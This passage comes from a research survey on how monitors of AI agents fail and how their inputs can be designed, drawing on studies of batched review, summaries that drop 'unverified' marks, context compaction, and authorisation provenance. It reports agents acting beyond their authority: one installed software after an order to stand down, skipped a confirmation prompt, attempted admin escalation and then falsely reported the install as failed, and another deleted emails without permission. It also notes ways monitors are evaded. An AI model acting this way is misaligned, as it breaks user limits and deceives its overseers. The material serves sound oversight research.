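A reviewer that sees the whole conversation, rather than just an earlier turn, may also see instructions, abandoned attempts and previous reviews. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared review in the original conversation with review in a fresh one. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with 5 planted errors, and then reviewed them under four conditions. Song ran each condition three times but later excluded one run of the first condition. The last column shows F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that are correct.

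| What the reviewer received | Planted errors found | Other findings per item | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation, first review | 28.3% | 4.2 | 27.1% |
| Whole conversation, including a first review | 22.7% | 4.4 | 21.7% |
| Fresh session, original request and item | 21.8% | 3.2 | 23.8% |
| Fresh session, item only | 27.1% | 3.1 | 28.6% |

The fresh session clearly beat a second review in the same conversation (p = 0.004), but its lead over a single review in that conversation could easily be chance (p = 0.26). The first version of the paper claimed this second lead as well. Song withdrew the claim after discovering that 92% of the findings in the excluded run appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results file. The difference would have been significant with that run included.

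A single review in the same conversation found slightly more of the planted errors than a review in a fresh session, and raised about a third more other findings. If the history of the work had made the reviewer lenient, we would expect fewer findings of both kinds. The other findings are only a rough measure of false alarms, because the scoring counted a real error as false if nobody had planted it. Every item contained errors, so the study did not measure how often a reviewer would object to sound work. Reviewers in the original conversation wrote in Korean and those in fresh sessions wrote in English, which may have affected both their reasoning and the scoring.

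*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) reports a much larger effect. One step of its system extracts a specification from the conversation, which a later step relies on. When the first step could also read the assistant's messages, the system's results fell from 80% to 40% on mathematics, from 53% to 11% on code and from 32% to 8% on database tasks. The assistant's mistakes had evidently entered the specification and carried through to the later step. These figures come from single trials and measure final results, not a catch rate or a false alarm rate. But the version that withholds the assistant's messages resembles Claude Code's classifier, which reads the user's messages without the agent's prose, and the drop in results suggests why that separation could matter.

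### Shared training, familiar style and comments

Restriction can remove descriptions, earlier turns and the history of a session because all of these are text in the monitor's input. What a model learned in training stays with it in a fresh session. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how much this limits a panel of models that answer the same questions. If k judges have an average error correlation φ, the panel is worth about

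n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, n is 9 / 4.128, or about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models grading other models' answers marked wrong answers as correct when they matched the grader's own. This inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those from the grader's own provider.

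The evidence is mixed on whether using a model from another company helps. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of judges from different providers were about as correlated as those of judges from the same provider. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable, and that harder questions explain little of this trend. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, the kind developers use as monitors.

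A second model seems to help in code and document review. Song's follow-up study, *When Does a Second Model Help?*, gave the same 30 items to models from other developers. One review by the original model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

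Using a different model as the reviewer may also reduce false alarms. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model that reviewed its own answers detected more errors than any other reviewer, but it also rejected 35% of the correct answers. It made 6.6 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 2.3 for a reviewer from another model family, and only the outside reviewer significantly improved accuracy.

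A preference for familiar style can also remain when the monitor sees less, because the style is part of the item it reviews. Khullar and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models gave higher scores to text that was predictable to them, as their own text is, and favoured the output of related models. The baseline result for code patches suggests that this preference does little harm when the question has a clear answer. It may matter more for essays or explanations, where quality is partly a matter of taste.

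Names and comments inside the item under review can act as descriptions. Alexopoulos and colleagues cite work in which changing only the variable names, comments or formatting altered the scores that models gave to programs. Studies disagree about how serious the problem of misleading comments is. Liu and Gao describe one study in which false safety claims in comments helped vulnerable code evade detection. In another they describe, which used 100 samples, hostile comments had no significant effect on the most advanced models. A code reviewer can work from a copy without comments, since the program normally runs the same without them. But a monitor that checks a deletion needs the file's name, even if the agent named the file "old-backup-safe-to-delete".

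## Reviewing one action or many

The designer of a monitor also has to decide how many actions it reviews at a time. An agent can plan several steps ahead, and a single call to the monitor can cover all of them. This saves money because every call repeats the same instructions. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) estimates that a call uses about 655 tokens regardless of how many actions it covers, plus 135 for each action. The total is 790 tokens per action when the monitor reviews actions singly, and 217 when it reviews eight at once. Han and colleagues also tested whether reviewing several actions together leads to better verdicts, as it might because the monitor can see where the plan is heading.

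### The experiment

The experiments used two benchmarks. In the retail benchmark, an agent serves the customers of an online shop by looking up orders, exchanging items and changing addresses. In AppWorld, an agent works across several simulated apps. The plans under review were the benchmarks' reference solutions. A language model, Qwen2.5-14B, wrote the plans only in side tests.

From each reference plan, the researchers picked an action that changes the database, such as an exchange, and made two versions of the plan up to that point. The clean version ends with the correct action, and the bad version ends with a wrong action that the shop's software would still accept, such as exchanging an item for a variant the customer did not ask for or cancelling another customer's order. A correct verdict accepts the clean version and rejects the bad one. This standard is objective because the wrong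 action leaves the database in a different state from the one the benchmark counts as success.

Each monitor judged the same final action as the last step in a unit of one, two, three, five or eight actions. With a unit of one, the agent has already carried out the earlier steps, and the monitor can read their results. With a unit of eight, the seven steps before the final action are still plans, so the monitor can read them but not their results.

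Six models served as the monitor. Three have openly available weights (Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-72B), and the researchers used the other three through their developers' services (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol).

### Informedness for short and long units

Han and colleagues score each monitor by its informedness (Section 5), which here is the share of bad plans it catches minus the share of clean plans it rejects:

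J = catch rate − false rejection rate.

A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that rejects good and bad plans equally often scores 0.

In the retail benchmark, Llama reviewing two actions at a time rejected 159 of 200 bad plans and 6 of 31 clean ones:

J = 159/200 − 6/31 = 0.795 − 0.194 = 0.601.

Reviewing eight at a time, it rejected 194 of the bad plans and 29 of the clean ones:

J = 194/200 − 29/31 = 0.970 − 0.935 = 0.035.

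With the longer unit, the monitor has 6 misses instead of 41, but it achieves this by refusing nearly every plan, including the correct ones.

| Monitor | Retail, 1 action | Retail, 2 | Retail, 8 | AppWorld, 1 action | AppWorld, 2 | AppWorld, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.346 | 0.602 | 0.035 | 0.501 | 0.336 | 0.185 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.277 | 0.422 | 0.000 | 0.365 | 0.361 | 0.050 |
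| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.666 | 0.501 | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.125 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.781 | 0.674 | −0.010 | 0.410 | 0.255 | 0.199 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.953 | 0.806 | 0.000 | 0.658 | 0.375 | 0.289 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.858 | 0.710 | 0.000 | 0.465 | 0.240 | 0.199 |

In both benchmarks, every monitor had its highest informedness when reviewing one or two actions. Llama scored highest with two in retail, which may be a quirk. When it reviewed one action at a time, it rejected 41.9% of clean plans, sometimes because it reported a mismatch between two identical lists of items. Han and colleagues attribute the improvement at two actions to the extra step of context. But adding meaningless filler to the one-action prompt also cut false rejections, to 22.6%, which they don't explain.

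Simple arithmetic shows how a longer unit can raise both rates. Suppose a monitor objects to a bad action with probability c = 0.8 and wrongly objects to a correct one with probability q = 0.1. It rejects the whole unit if it objects to any action in it. If its objections are independent and the unit has L actions, at most one of them bad, then

J(L) = (1 − q)^(L−1) × (c − q).

For a single action, the catch rate is 80%, the false rejection rate is 10% and J is 0.70. For eight actions, the catch rate rises to 90%, but the false rejection rate rises to 57% and J falls to about 0.33. All the additional catches are bad plans that the monitor rejected only because it objected to a correct step.

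### Facts that do not exist yet

A long unit also deprives the monitor of facts. Suppose a plan looks up a customer's order and the available colours of a lamp, then exchanges the customer's lamp for item 4471. A monitor that reviews only the exchange can read the result of the second lookup and check that item 4471 is the blue lamp the customer wanted. A monitor that reviews all three steps together does so before either lookup has run, so it has no results to check against. Han and colleagues call this observation deprivation. In one of their retail cases, Llama rejected a correct exchange in a unit of five actions because the order "has not been observed yet".

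To measure the effect, they ran the reference plans, recorded what each step returned, and inserted those results into the long units. Llama judged the same plans again with every result except the final action's. A deployed monitor could not have this information, because the steps would not have run.

| Llama's input | Bad plans caught | Clean plans rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, 2 actions | 79.5% | 19.4% | 0.601 |
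| Retail, 8 actions, results withheld | 97.0% | 93.5% | 0.035 |
| Retail, 8 actions, results replayed | 78.0% | 29.0% | 0.490 |
| AppWorld, 1 action | 82.1% | 32.0% | 0.501 |
| AppWorld, 8 actions, results withheld | 100% | 81.5% | 0.185 |
| AppWorld, 8 actions, results replayed | 97.4% | 62.5% | 0.349 |

In retail, replay recovered about 80% of what Llama had lost between its best unit and the longest one (0.455 of 0.566). It recovered about half in AppWorld, where there was less to restore because 44% of the steps returned nothing. Padding the long retail prompts with filler did not reduce false rejections, so the improvement came from the content of the results.

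Replay may also have helped by stopping Llama from looking for faults in the replayed steps, since Llama was told in the prompt that it could rely on their results as if the steps had run. Han and colleagues therefore describe observation deprivation as a major cause of the decline, but not the only one.

The monitors' instructions allowed them to approve a change to the database only if every important identifier appeared in a result they had read, and required them to stop at any step that depended on an earlier step in the same unit. The instructions therefore arguably required monitors to refuse some clean plans, although the scoring counted these refusals as mistakes. Much of the decline may come from monitors refusing to approve what they could not verify, rather than from poor reasoning about long plans.

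Letting Llama defer a decision partly addressed this. In retail, it deferred on 19 of the 31 clean eight-action units, citing a missing observation in 18 of them. Among the plans it did decide, J still fell from 0.623 for two actions to 0.177 for eight. In AppWorld, however, there was no clear difference between short and long units when Llama could defer.

A deployed system could try to predict the missing results. When Qwen2.5-14B did this for the eight-action retail units, its predictions recovered about 10% of what replay had, the same as meaningless text placed in the same fields. Its predicted details matched the real ones 6.5% of the time.

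### More planned actions are not more evidence

The monitor had less to read when it reviewed more planned actions at once. The median retail prompt shrank from 4,927 tokens for one action to 3,264 for eight, because it no longer included the results of the earlier steps. The monitor that reviewed one action was therefore better informed. The experiment gives no reason to hide what an agent has already done, and it does not conflict with OpenAI's use of monitors that read the whole trajectory, since those records include the results.

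But long records can make monitors less accurate. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Two were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session scores did not predict the drop.

Reviewing a whole plan also has an advantage that informedness does not measure. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for checking agents, points out that a check of the full plan can reject it before any irreversible step, whereas a check during execution cannot cover actions the agent has not yet generated. For example, an agent might plan to pay Halden Print a deposit now and later a balance that Ruiz never approved. A monitor that reviews one action at a time may release the deposit before the balance comes up for review. A company could review the plan once for such problems and still check each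 payment when it is due.

### Choosing the length case by case

Han and colleagues also tried to beat a fixed short unit. Choosing the length according to the tool the agent was about to use did about as well as the best fixed length in five of the six combinations of open-weight model and benchmark. In the sixth, it raised Qwen2.5-14B's score on AppWorld from 0.365 to 0.471. A majority vote over all five lengths did worse in all six. Starting with a short unit and moving to eight actions when the monitor was unsure gained at most 0.05, in two of the six, at 12% to 23% extra cost. That gain is optimistic because the researchers tuned the thresholds on the test data.

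If someone who already knew the answers had picked the best length for each retail plan, Llama would have scored 0.903. The different lengths lead to different mistakes, but none of the methods reliably identified in advance which verdict to trust.

In another variant, the monitor can read a whole unit of actions but approve only some of them. Llama judged each of the eight retail actions in a unit separately, and the agent could carry out only those before the first rejection. This let through 52% of the correct steps, compared with 6.5% when one rejection blocked the whole unit. Both rules let through only 1.5% of the bad final actions.

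### Real drafts and deliberate misconduct

The near-total rejection of long retail plans probably overstates the rejection rate a company would see. When Qwen2.5-14B drafted the plans, Llama rejected 9% of the correct one-action drafts and 28% of the correct eight-action drafts, compared with 94% of the eight-action reference plans. The rate for drafts reached 29% at three actions and did not rise further. Drafts are easier to accept because they are mainly lookups, while every reference plan in the test ended with a change to the database. The researchers had no matching set of bad drafts, so they could not calculate J for the drafts.

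The main results also overstate how well monitors catch errors in long units, because the error was always in the last action. When the researchers moved it to the fourth of eight retail actions, Qwen2.5-14B caught it 24% of the time, compared with 100% when it came last.

The evidence comes from two benchmarks and six models that had no special training as monitors. The retail result also rests on only 31 clean plans from 17 tasks, and the 95% interval for Llama's best score runs from 0.45 to 0.74. More importantly, the errors were isolated slips inserted by software. An agent trying to deceive its monitor could hide a bad action in the middle of a batch or divide the harm among several actions. The researchers did test two-part errors, but in all 100 cases the final action was harmful on its own, and Llama caught all of them at every length. The experiment therefore does not show how well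 short units work when each action is harmless by itself.

### What a one-action monitor has to carry forward

Such cases are common among coordination conditions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Injected text in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, so someone can spot the violation only by connecting the file to the rows it came from and to the user's original restriction.

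When a condition depends on earlier events, a monitor can still review actions one at a time if software keeps a record of those events. After each event e_t, the software updates the record to S_t = F(S_{t−1}, e_t). The monitor then uses the record to judge the next action a, giving the verdict V = g(a, S_t). What the record has to contain depends on the condition.

| Condition | What one action leaves out | What the record must carry forward |
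|---|---|---|
| The user's restriction on sharing | What the attached file contains | The user's exact words and how the agent made the file |
| Approval before a refund | Whether approval came first | The approval, its time and the refund it covers |
| An approval good for one payment | Whether an earlier payment used it | Each approval's remaining validity |
| A spending limit | What the agent has already spent | A running total |
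| Ownership of a file to be deleted | Who created the file | The creator and any later transfer |
| A handoff that requires notice | Whether the notice will follow | The duty still open |

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, keep this kind of record in two forms. One stores facts, such as the caller's identity or a document's source, and the other stores counts and totals. Ordinary code then checks both against fixed rules. This suits a spending limit better than asking a language model to add up past payments.

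Tracing files is harder. Hossain and colleagues' software treats a new file as inheriting the history of everything the agent read to make it, so that no sensitive source disappears from the record. But legitimate summary totals also come from the raw rows, so the record must include what the agent did with the rows as well as the fact that it used them. If the record is incomplete, the software returns "unknown" instead of treating the action as safe. In their tests, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations.

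They also measured how much the history helps people, in a study where 80 volunteers approved or refused an agent's requests. With only a bare description of the next action, volunteers refused 54 of 120 unsafe requests and 10 of 120 legitimate ones, giving J = 0.37. With the exact action, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier events, they refused 81 and 15, giving J = 0.55. Both refusal rates rose, as they did with longer units in Han and colleagues' experiment, but here refusals of unsafe requests rose much more than refusals of legitimate ones. A display that linked the relevant events reached J = 0.62, though its advantage over the log could be due to chance. It did not help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either the linked display or the log.

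A record of past actions cannot show whether a condition about later actions will be met. Suppose Ruiz approves the payment to Halden Print on the condition that the agent sends her the receipt afterwards. When the agent makes the payment, it has not yet broken the condition. Xiao and colleagues' software treats such a requirement as pending and reports a violation only if the session ends without the required action. By then the money has gone, so a company that cannot accept this risk would have to change the condition, for example by having its own software send the receipt.

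## Summaries or original records as evidence of what was authorised

A record of everything an agent has done can soon become too long to send to a monitor with every action, so developers often have a language model summarise it for the monitor. Claude Code's permission check also receives restricted input, but it gets the user's messages as the user wrote them. A summary replaces the original wording, and which qualifications it keeps depends on the model that writes it.

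When a monitor checks whether an action was authorised, one missing qualification can change its verdict. An agent may report that someone authorised an action but that nobody has verified this. If a summariser drops the second part, the authorisation looks settled to the monitor. Hu (2026) measured how much this omission changes monitors' verdicts in *Silence Is Endorsement*. Ordinary handoffs between the parts of an agent system can cause it, even without an attacker.

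### The same claim with and without its mark

Hu wrote 40 risky workplace actions that are proper only if someone has authorised them, such as giving a contractor temporary access to an analytics dashboard. Another 16 actions were routine, and a monitor should approve them in any case. Each monitor judged every action four times, each time with a different note. The first note contained no claim about authorisation. The second contained a claim that the action was authorised, attributed to the planning agent and marked as unverified. In the third, the same claim had no attribution or mark, and in the fourth it was marked as verified.

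Nine of the eleven monitors were open-weight models with at most 14 billion parameters. The other two, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-4o-mini, ran on their developers' servers. The table shows six monitors' approval of the 40 risky actions. For open-weight models, this is the average probability the model assigned to approving.

| Monitor | No claim | Marked unverified | Mark removed | Marked verified |
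|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Removing the mark showing that a claim was unverified raised approval from about 5% to 60% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 9% to 98% for Qwen2.5-14B. Without the mark, an unverified claim had almost the same effect as a verified one. Five of the eleven monitors clearly responded to the mark. Others approved most of the actions even when the mark was present, so preserving it would not have made much difference for them.

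The note lost both its attribution and its "unverified" mark, and either could have been lowering the approval rate. In a separate test, Hu kept the attribution and removed only the mark. A compressed version of Qwen2.5-14B still approved 87% of the risky actions, compared with 16% when the mark was present. For Llama, the attribution alone lowered approval from 60% to 19%. Attributing a claim to the requester is therefore enough to make some monitors approve far fewer risky actions, but others do so only when the note also says that nobody has checked the claim.

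The mark also made monitors reject more routine actions. Llama approved 70% of them without the mark and 40% with it. Its informedness was still higher with the mark, at about 0.35 compared with 0.10.

Hu also added unsupported authorisation claims to requests from two existing safety benchmarks. Average approval of harmful prompts in WildGuard rose from 15.6% to 29.8%, and approval of unsafe tool use in ATBench rose from 53.0% to 73.5%. But approval of harmless items rose too, from about 51% to 73% in WildGuard and from 72% to 86% in ATBench. The claims made monitors more lenient in general, as the assurances about secure code did in section 5.

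### Where the mark disappears

Hu measured how often the mark gets lost at two common steps in an agent system. A summariser rewrites one agent's message for the next, and a memory compressor shortens it for storage. Two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, judged whether the result still made clear that nobody had verified the claim.

The summarisers lost this information completely in 10% to 13% of 60 summaries, and nearly all the losses came from the smallest model. The memory compressors did much worse, with losses across 250 stored notes ranging from 36% for Mistral-7B to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. The same Llama model had kept the information in all 12 of its summaries, so its failure seems to come from writing a memory note rather than from an inability to understand the mark.

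Hu then chained the steps together. One component proposed an action, a small Qwen model summarised the proposal, a larger one compressed it for memory, and a monitor gave the verdict.

| Monitor | Risky actions approved, mark intact | Risky actions approved, after the chain | Routine actions rejected, mark intact | Routine actions rejected, after the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 81% | 57% | 0% |
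| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 67% | 47% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 57% | 100% | 0% |

Average informedness hardly changed, from about 0.29 with the mark intact to 0.32 after the chain, because the monitors also stopped rejecting routine actions. A company that relies on the monitor to stop unauthorised payments is still worse off, since most of the risky actions now get through.

Losing the mark accounts for only part of the rise to 57–81%. The chain also changed the length and tone of the notes, and sometimes dropped the authorisation claim altogether. For each monitor, Hu examined 15 risky actions whose notes had lost the mark, and in 11 of them the claim was gone too. In those cases, the monitor approved an action with no evidence that it had been authorised.

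A better summariser helped only a little. When Hu replaced the small summariser with Llama-3.1-8B, wording about the missing verification survived in 98% of cases, up from 59%. The two monitors still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions, about 10 percentage points less than before. The better summaries often stated the authorisation in the main clause and moved the caveat to the end, where it was no longer clearly attached to the claim. Restoring the mark at the end of the 15 damaged notes still left approval between 41% and 69%.

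### Why a warning to the monitor is unreliable

A developer might instead tell the monitor to accept an authorisation only if someone has verified it. Hu tried this on six of the open-weight models. The instruction removed the effect of losing the mark for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, but increased it for Qwen2.5-1.5B. It also made Llama-3.1-8B reject many routine requests, even when the note marked their authorisation as verified.

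All the models in these tests were small or fairly old, and a stronger model would probably follow the instruction more consistently. But it would still have only the summary to work from. If the summariser drops "unverified" from one note and "verified" from another, the monitor cannot tell which note was verified, just as the monitor in section 1 could not find the withdrawn approvals.

### Prohibitions that a summary drops

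Summaries can also lose the user's own instructions. When a conversation becomes too long for a model to process, software often replaces the earlier part with a summary, a step called compaction. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked the AI agent OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so, but it deleted hundreds of emails. Yue says in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* that her large inbox triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. This is her own diagnosis, and she was unsure whether she had removed every instruction telling the agent to be proactive.

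*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a similar failure in which the summary also changed the task. The user had asked for suggestions and forbidden any action without permission. After compaction, the summary presented the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten without approval.

In real coding sessions, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to avoid six times more often than specifications of what to build. An agent can reread project files from disk, but the user's instructions often exist only in the conversation.

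If the monitor reads the same compacted conversation as the agent, neither sees a prohibition that the summary omits. *Lost in Context Compaction* proposes extracting such constraints and storing them separately from the summary, and *Governance Decay* (2026) proposes a remedy called Constraint Pinning. Extraction depends on recognising which sentences are constraints. Keeping the user's messages word for word avoids that problem but takes more space.

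### Provenance as a field

Hu proposes that agent systems attach the verification status to the claim as structured data, and that the monitor read it directly. For Ruiz's approval of the payment to Halden Print, this data could record whether the approval was verified, by which system and when, and the number of the original record. Ordinary software could then refuse the payment if the status were missing, without a model having to notice the omission.

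Hu tested whether the status survives a summariser when it is in a structured format, but did not build this system. With Llama-3.1-8B as the summariser, the status survived in 10% of cases when it was in a JSON field (a labelled entry in a common data format) and in 100% when it was in ordinary prose. But with Qwen2.5-7B, it survived in 85% to 88% of cases in the field and only 20% to 25% in prose. The format alone is therefore not enough, and software has to carry the field past the summariser so that no model can rewrite it.

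It also matters who can write to the field. In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) simulated a medical reimbursement in which a patient's agent passes an authorisation to a hospital's agent, which passes it to an insurer's agent. The authorisation has separate fields for the amount, beneficiary, treatment and permitted action. Software calculates a code from these fields and a secret key. If someone without the key changes a field, the code no longer matches.

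The system rejected 14 of 15 kinds of attack, including reuse of an old authorisation and changes to the amount. It missed the one in which agents expanded the permission as they passed it on. It checked that the right agents had handled the authorisation in the right order, but not that each had passed on only powers it had received. The full set of protections added about 5 milliseconds of processing time.

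In a separate experiment, the hospital's agent turned dishonest while holding the secret key, which the design shares among the agents that create or check authorisations. It raised the maximum amount from €120 to €9,000 and calculated a new code. The insurer's agent accepted the result, because the code proves only that someone with the key wrote the authorisation. Donno and colleagues suggest preserving a signature from the party that originally gave the authority. In the payment example, the approvals system could sign Ruiz's approval with a key that the payment agent does not have. The agent could then deliver the approval but could not change the amount without invalidating the signature.

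### An unapproved installation in a university laboratory

An incident at a University of Cincinnati laboratory shows how an agent's account of its own actions can differ from the original records. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) reconstructs the incident from system logs, command histories and messages. The laboratory used six agents. The primary agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, handled daily operations and could run almost any command on the laboratory's computer. An oversight agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed work independently. The times below are counted from when the head of the laboratory forwarded an online discussion of a software tool to the primary agent.

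| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 hours before | The head shares information about the tool with both agents. The primary agent recommends installing it immediately, but the oversight agent objects. The head decides to wait, and the oversight agent tells the primary agent to stand down. The primary agent acknowledges this. |
| 0 to 2 minutes | The head forwards the discussion and asks for the day's insights. The primary agent presents the tool as the solution to the laboratory's technical problems. |
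| 2 to 3 minutes | The head says "continué", meaning "keep talking". The agent treats this as approval and starts installing in the same turn. |
| 3 to 4 minutes | The installer asks for confirmation and the attempt fails. The agent repeats the command with an option that skips the question. This installs 107 add-ons and overwrites the register of the laboratory's own 17. |
| 6 to 7 minutes | The agent tries to set up a login, but a program is missing. It installs that program for the whole computer. |
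| 9 to 10 minutes | The login fails again. The agent tries to install another package with administrator rights, and the operating system refuses. |
| 12 minutes | The head asks what the agent is installing and tells it to stop. It does. |
| 18 hours | The oversight agent finds and removes the program installed for the whole computer, but misses the add-ons and the damaged register. |
| 3 days | A forensic review finds the remaining damage. |

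The forwarded material was ordinary content that was not written to manipulate an AI system and contained no request to install anything. Cuadros and Maiga provisionally use "ambient persuasion" for cases in which such content precedes an unauthorised action. They do not claim that the content caused the action in this case. The agent had already favoured the tool, and it had guidelines both to ask when uncertain and to be resourceful before asking. The laboratory also had no policy on installing software, and nothing enforced the instruction to stand down.

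Cuadros built and operated the system and took part in the incident, so he was not an outside investigator. The logs are good evidence for the sequence of commands, but the explanation of why the agent acted is much less certain.

### Which kinds of independence mattered

Cuadros and Maiga credit the detection to five properties of the oversight. The oversight agent used a different model from the primary agent, worked in a separate context, and examined original data instead of the primary agent's summaries. The two agents exchanged messages through files instead of live, and the head of the laboratory could read those messages.

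This single incident involved all five properties, so it offers no comparison with a system that lacked one of them. The logs can still show which facts someone needed to find the damage, and where those facts were.

The primary agent's later report makes the strongest case for reading original data. About 18 hours after the incident, the primary agent told the oversight agent that it had tried to install the add-ons but that "the process failed" because of a missing dependency. In fact, the add-ons and the program were installed. The oversight agent found the program by listing the software on the computer, and could not have learned of it from the report. The report did mention an attempted installation, though, so a careful reader who knew of the earlier decision could have recognised a violation from the report alone.

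Having the original data did not guarantee a complete review either. The oversight agent checked the installed packages but not the add-on folder or the add-on register, so it missed most of the damage.

Human visibility also mattered, though not quite in the way the paper's list describes. The agent stopped when the head told it to, almost certainly because of his message, judging by the logs. But he noticed the problem in his own conversation with the primary agent, not in the messages between agents. By then the operating system had blocked the attempt to gain administrator rights, which prevented a more serious escalation before any reviewer intervened. The five properties don't include this block.

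The case for using a different model is weaker. When the two agents received the same information about the tool, the Gemini agent recommended it and the Claude agent objected. The difference may come from their training or from their roles, since one ran daily operations and the other reviewed proposals. Finding an unapproved program in a list probably didn't require a different model. A second Gemini agent with the list and the earlier decision might have found it too.

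The effect of separate context is hard to assess for a similar reason. The oversight agent never received the material that preceded the installation, but six hours earlier it had considered an enthusiastic discussion of the same tool and rejected the idea, so it might also have resisted the later material if it had seen it. Knowing about the decision to stand down may have helped the agent more than not seeing that material, because that decision was why the program was unauthorised.

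The incident shows the drawback of asynchronous exchange more clearly than its benefit. Communicating through files may have kept the primary agent from persuading the oversight agent, but there was no live conversation to compare it with. The oversight agent ran only when the head opened a session, so it could not respond during the 12 minutes when the damage occurred.

### Selecting original fields or rewriting them

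In a later structured interview with the head of the laboratory, the primary agent described its actions as a violation of an explicit order, although its earlier report had described a technical failure. The agent was answering different questions, while the logs of the event remained unchanged. A monitor that relied on the agent's summary could have received either version.

The main difference between selecting and summarising is that a summary depends on its writer as well as the original record. A selection rule fixed in advance always gives the monitor the same input for the same record, whereas a summary can also vary with anything that affects its writer, such as what the writer has read, how someone questioned it and what it is trying to achieve. These influences can change the monitor's input, and so its verdict, even when the record is the same.

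Selection has this advantage only if the agent does not choose the fields. An agent that picks which records to forward can omit the decision to stand down without altering any record. The designer's choice can also be too narrow, as the oversight agent's first review was. Some fields make sense only together. If a monitor received just the installation command and the word "continué", it might treat the word as consent, much as auto mode accepted a general request as permission for a specific action. If it also received the order to stand down, it would have a clear reason to block the command.

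Software can select and arrange evidence without rewriting it. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a tool that uses fixed rules and no language model to copy passages from an agent's records, keep the location of each one, and group related ones. They then tested eight models as monitors, with the original material and with the tool's arrangement of it.

In 100 real coding sessions, the monitors had to identify a decision that the user should verify and cite evidence for it. On average, they cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 56% of sessions with the tool and 51% without it. In another test, Sun and colleagues changed the behaviour of programs, and the monitors had to find the changes. Here the tool also narrowed down which code the monitors read, which helped them find evidence more than it helped them interpret it. Their average score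 for locating the changed code rose from 0.41 to 0.56, while their score for explaining the change rose from 0.41 to 0.44.

The study compared selection with complete records, not with summaries, and did not test authorisation specifically. It shows that a designer can reduce or organise what a monitor reads without asking a model to restate it. If a record is so long that the monitor still needs a summary, the summary can supply the background while the monitor receives the facts that decide the check (Ruiz's approval, any withdrawal and the verification status) as original fields. The agent under review should not write the summary, because whoever writes it can still influence the verdict.

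## Several agents under a shared limit

Suppose three agents at a company are preparing for a trade fair with a shared budget of €100,000. Each spends €40,000, one on the stand, one on advertising and one on printing. Each purchase serves its agent's task and is well below the limit. A monitor that reviews each agent's record separately will find nothing wrong, but the company has overspent by €20,000.

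If the agents spend x₁, x₂ and x₃, the condition is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 100. The first agent's record contains only x₁ = 40. The condition holds if the other two spent 30 each and fails if they spent 40 each, but the first agent's record is the same in both cases. The record is therefore not sufficient in the sense of section 1. The agent's chain of thought would not help either, unless the agent had learned what the others spent.

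Giving each agent its own monitor doesn't solve the problem. The three records are identical in every way relevant to the limit, so monitors that apply the same standard will either approve all three purchases or block all three, even though the company could have afforded two. If each monitor instead approves at random, independently and with probability 2/3, the chance that exactly two purchases go ahead is 3 × (2/3)² × (1/3) = 4/9, and the chance that all three do is (2/3)³, or about 30%.

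A monitor that sees only some of the records can sometimes prove that the company broke the limit, but it can't prove that the company stayed within it. If two agents have spent 60 and 50, the company has broken the limit whatever the third agent spent, assuming no refunds. If they have spent 40 and 40, the monitor can't tell whether the total is within the limit without knowing what the third agent spent.

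### Which tasks can be split

Ju (2026), in *When Coordination Is Avoidable*, explains this difference with an idea from distributed computing. A task is monotonic if later events can add to earlier conclusions but never require withdrawing them. An analysis of five regional markets is monotonic, because a new report on one region leaves the conclusions about the others valid. Checking whether spending is within budget is not monotonic, because the answer can be yes when spending is 80 and no when it reaches 120.

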